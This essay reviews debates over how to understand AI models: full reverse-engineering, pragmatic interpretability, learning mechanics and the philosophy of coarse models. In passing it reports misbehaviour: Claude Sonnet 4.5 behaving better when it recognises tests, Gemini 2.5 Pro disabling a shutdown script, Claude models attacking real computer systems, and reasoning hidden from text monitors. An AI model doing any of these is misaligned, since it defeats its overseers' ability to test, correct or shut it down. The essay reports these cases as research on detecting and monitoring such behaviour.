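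Partial knowledge of a neural network is more useful for interventions than for predictions, because a researcher who changes one activation can let the network itself calculate everything else. The biologists had to calculate Erk's activity from the rates. Biologists can intervene too, as Brown's team did when they blocked PI3K with a drug, but they can't restore the same cell and repeat the experiment with a single change.

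When researchers switch off one component of a network, others may compensate, which makes the component look less important than it is. Researchers call this self-repair.

### The case against reverse-engineering

Hendrycks and Hiscott begin with how scientists study other complex systems. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the effects of single neurons. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to grasp might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If such an explanation captured the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

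Any explanation that short has to leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to miss the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also think the field has a poor record. For example, saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, but one method's maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. They prefer representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge.

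Their point about unusual cases is good, but it applies at least as much to coarse forecasts, because a benchmark score leaves out far more than a circuit analysis does.

*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) makes a more theoretical case. Some systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that no simplified model can predict their future state and the only way to find out is to let them run. The essay argues that ecosystems and brains are like this and that very capable AI systems probably will be too. If so, the most efficient way to learn what a model will do in an environment is to run it there. The essay cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it, and by the essay's account it failed.

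Coarse models also have limits, according to the essay. They should hold up in unfamiliar conditions if their basic assumptions are roughly right, but they can answer few questions and usually predict only the direction of an effect. Biologists celebrate Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have equal numbers of male and female offspring, partly because such exact predictions are rare. The forecast that varied training favours reward-seeking is more typical, because it gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

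Irreducibility rules out less than the essay suggests, because knowledge of a mechanism can still support a coarse forecast. A reader replied that nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Running the model also doesn't help if nobody knows which situation to test, or if the test would be dangerous.

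### The case for full understanding

Deception is the main reason to want more than behavioural tests. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares such tests to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may tell you something, but you can't rely on them. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal most of a model's problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

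The goal was ambitious given how much remained to be mapped. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Hendrycks and Hiscott answer that the comparison to an MRI supports a coarser approach, because a real MRI scan shows which areas of the brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron.

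Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives two further reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The first is that understanding a model can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, such as that the model is scheming or that it isn't. Gao compares this to finding a bug with a debugger, which shows a program's inner state, instead of guessing from the program's output. The second is that future models will differ from present ones, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Knowing why the method works makes it easier to predict which changes would break it.

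Gao also sees progress. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, which contain more than 1,500 channels at 64 per head. A newer method explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it does this in models specially trained to have few connections, and Gao only expects that it can be extended to ordinary models. Every existing method scores zero on the field's strictest tests of an explanation.

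A critic in the comments doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle. A person could look up only the part of the explanation that bears on a question, without remembering the rest. But to be certain of the answer, they would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overrides it. This is a serious problem for rare behaviours, because one that appears once in a million prompts could easily depend on what a circuit leaves out, even if the circuit accounts for nearly all of the model's performance on a task.

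Anthropic's interpretability team historically focused mainly on understanding networks fully, but it now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor only its text may miss more. The team is giving up some of its ambition because it thinks interpretability is now needed more urgently.

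Others still hold to the larger goal. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to remain a black box. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

### The pragmatic case

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year before Anthropic's. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that progress towards complete reverse-engineering, by the team and by others, has been disappointing. The team now chooses a practical problem, sets a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

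Its main example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to derive a "steering vector", a direction in the activations that represents awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%, though they understood very little of what else was happening in the model. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this one pair of prompts.

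The 8% is better evidence than the 0%, but it doesn't measure what the model does in real use. The steering only partly removed the problem, and it could have changed the model's behaviour through side effects. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

Sometimes the simplest way to investigate a model's behaviour doesn't involve its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

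One comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact will miss such discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a field stops pursuing understanding once it measures progress by successful interventions. The team that proposed the pragmatic approach also warns that a good score can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on a test made of such cases but fail on real deception.

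Still, the pragmatists' position fits the evidence from biology best. They mostly intervene on the working network and check the result, so they don't need a nearly complete explanation of it. They see reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, but argue that an additional researcher would probably achieve more on another.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues want a mathematical theory, which they call learning mechanics, that uses aggregate quantities to describe how training proceeds and what it produces, just as statistical mechanics describes a gas without following each particle. Researchers would derive scaling laws from the network's design, its data and its update rule instead of fitting them to past training runs. They can so far derive the exponents in these laws only in simplified settings.

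This approach has had some practical success with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Under the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so developers can't copy it from a small network to a large one. Theorists worked out how to adjust the settings with width so that the best rate stays nearly constant. Developers can now find it on a narrow network, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a wide one. The theory strictly applies only in the limit of infinite width, and it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary sizes.

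Simon's team compares learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. They think all three are necessary. Learning mechanics would be too low-level to identify what a feature means, but it could test assumptions that interpretability relies on, for example that features are directions in the activations or that each behaviour is located in a small part of the network. They cite Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), among others, as calling for firmer foundations of this sort in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

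If it succeeds, learning mechanics could repair premise 3 by explaining which coarse variables are sufficient and when they stop being sufficient. It would do less for premise 2, because it is meant to predict the average case accurately, and Simon's team expects it to break down for small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. A backdoor deliberately trained into a model may well be such a case.

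### Is a successful coarse description true?

A coarse description can predict well without being true of the system. Philosophers of science disagree about what to infer from a theory's predictive success. Realists infer that the theory is at least approximately true, while instrumentalists treat it as a tool for prediction and draw no such conclusion.

Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, applies this debate to sloppy models. Their proponents say that sloppiness explains why science works. Cells and materials depend on a huge number of details, yet simple models predict their behaviour, supposedly because most of those details hardly matter. Freeborn replies that this only replaces one question with another, namely why so many real systems are sloppy. The theorem about smooth models partly answers that, but leaves open why real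 systems should be so smooth. Similarly, if neural networks' predictions stay close together because of patterns in the training data, someone still has to explain why natural data have those patterns, which Simon's team lists as an open problem.

Freeborn accepts a minimal realism about the stiff combinations, because they would keep their values if scientists replaced the simple model with a more detailed one. But their meaning may change. In the full cell-signalling model, a protein called C3G affects Erk through a chain of four reactions with eight parameters. The reduced model replaces the chain with one direct link and one number. That number looks like a reaction rate, but the full model contains no such reaction.

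Sloppiness also protects a model against only some kinds of error. The simple model will still work if a forecaster is badly wrong about the sloppy parameters or moves to a more detailed model of the same family. But sloppiness does not protect it against an alternative that nobody has thought of. Newton's law of gravity, for example, gave way to general relativity, which started from different assumptions rather than refining the same equations.

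An instrumentalist can accept all of this and keep using the model as long as its "general capability" factor predicts language models' scores, without deciding whether such a capability exists inside them. Freeborn reaches a similar conclusion, valuing sloppy models for "a kind of provisional robustness" whether or not they are literally true.

The dispute matters in practice for AI forecasts when conditions change. "This model is honest" and "this model pleases graders" can predict the same test results, so an instrumentalist has no reason to prefer either. But anyone who uses an honesty score to predict what the model will do when it believes nobody is grading is assuming that the first description is true.

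Mechanistic explanations have the same problem, since several can pass the same tests. Lee and colleagues imagine a neuron in a translation model that makes the Spanish word for "doctor" masculine. If all the doctors in the training text are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron might respond to doctors or to men. Only the first would be evidence of bias. Sentences about women who are doctors, or men who aren't, could show which one it responds to.

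### Uses that don't depend on forecasting

Even if coarse variables were enough for every forecast, some work would still require access to a model's internals.

Interpretability can help developers repair a model when they can't remove a misleading pattern from its training data. Researchers supervised by Google DeepMind's team prevented emergent misalignment without changing the data by blocking certain concepts in the activations during fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues describe a medical system that identifies features in a knee X-ray, then uses them to judge the severity of arthritis. Its predictions improved considerably when experts corrected those features. Such repairs are often unreliable in language models, where the same steering can work on one prompt and fail or cause side effects on another.

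The law requires some decisions, such as those on mortgages, to be explainable, so an accurate forecast of the outcome isn't enough. Investigators also need to know why a model did something after it has happened. Lindsey's team has examined incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. Understanding these incidents depends largely on what the model was representing internally when it acted, which even an accurate forecast of its behaviour doesn't reveal. Investigators also have an easier task than forecasters because they know which prompt to study.

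Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help find a planted flaw in a model that people already suspect, but not that a model is safe if the tools find nothing.

A detector also loses its value if developers train against it, because the training may hide the signal without removing the aim. Amodei therefore recommends treating interpretability like a hidden test set. He says developers should be very hesitant to train a model on interpretability results and should limit how often they use them to adjust a training run.
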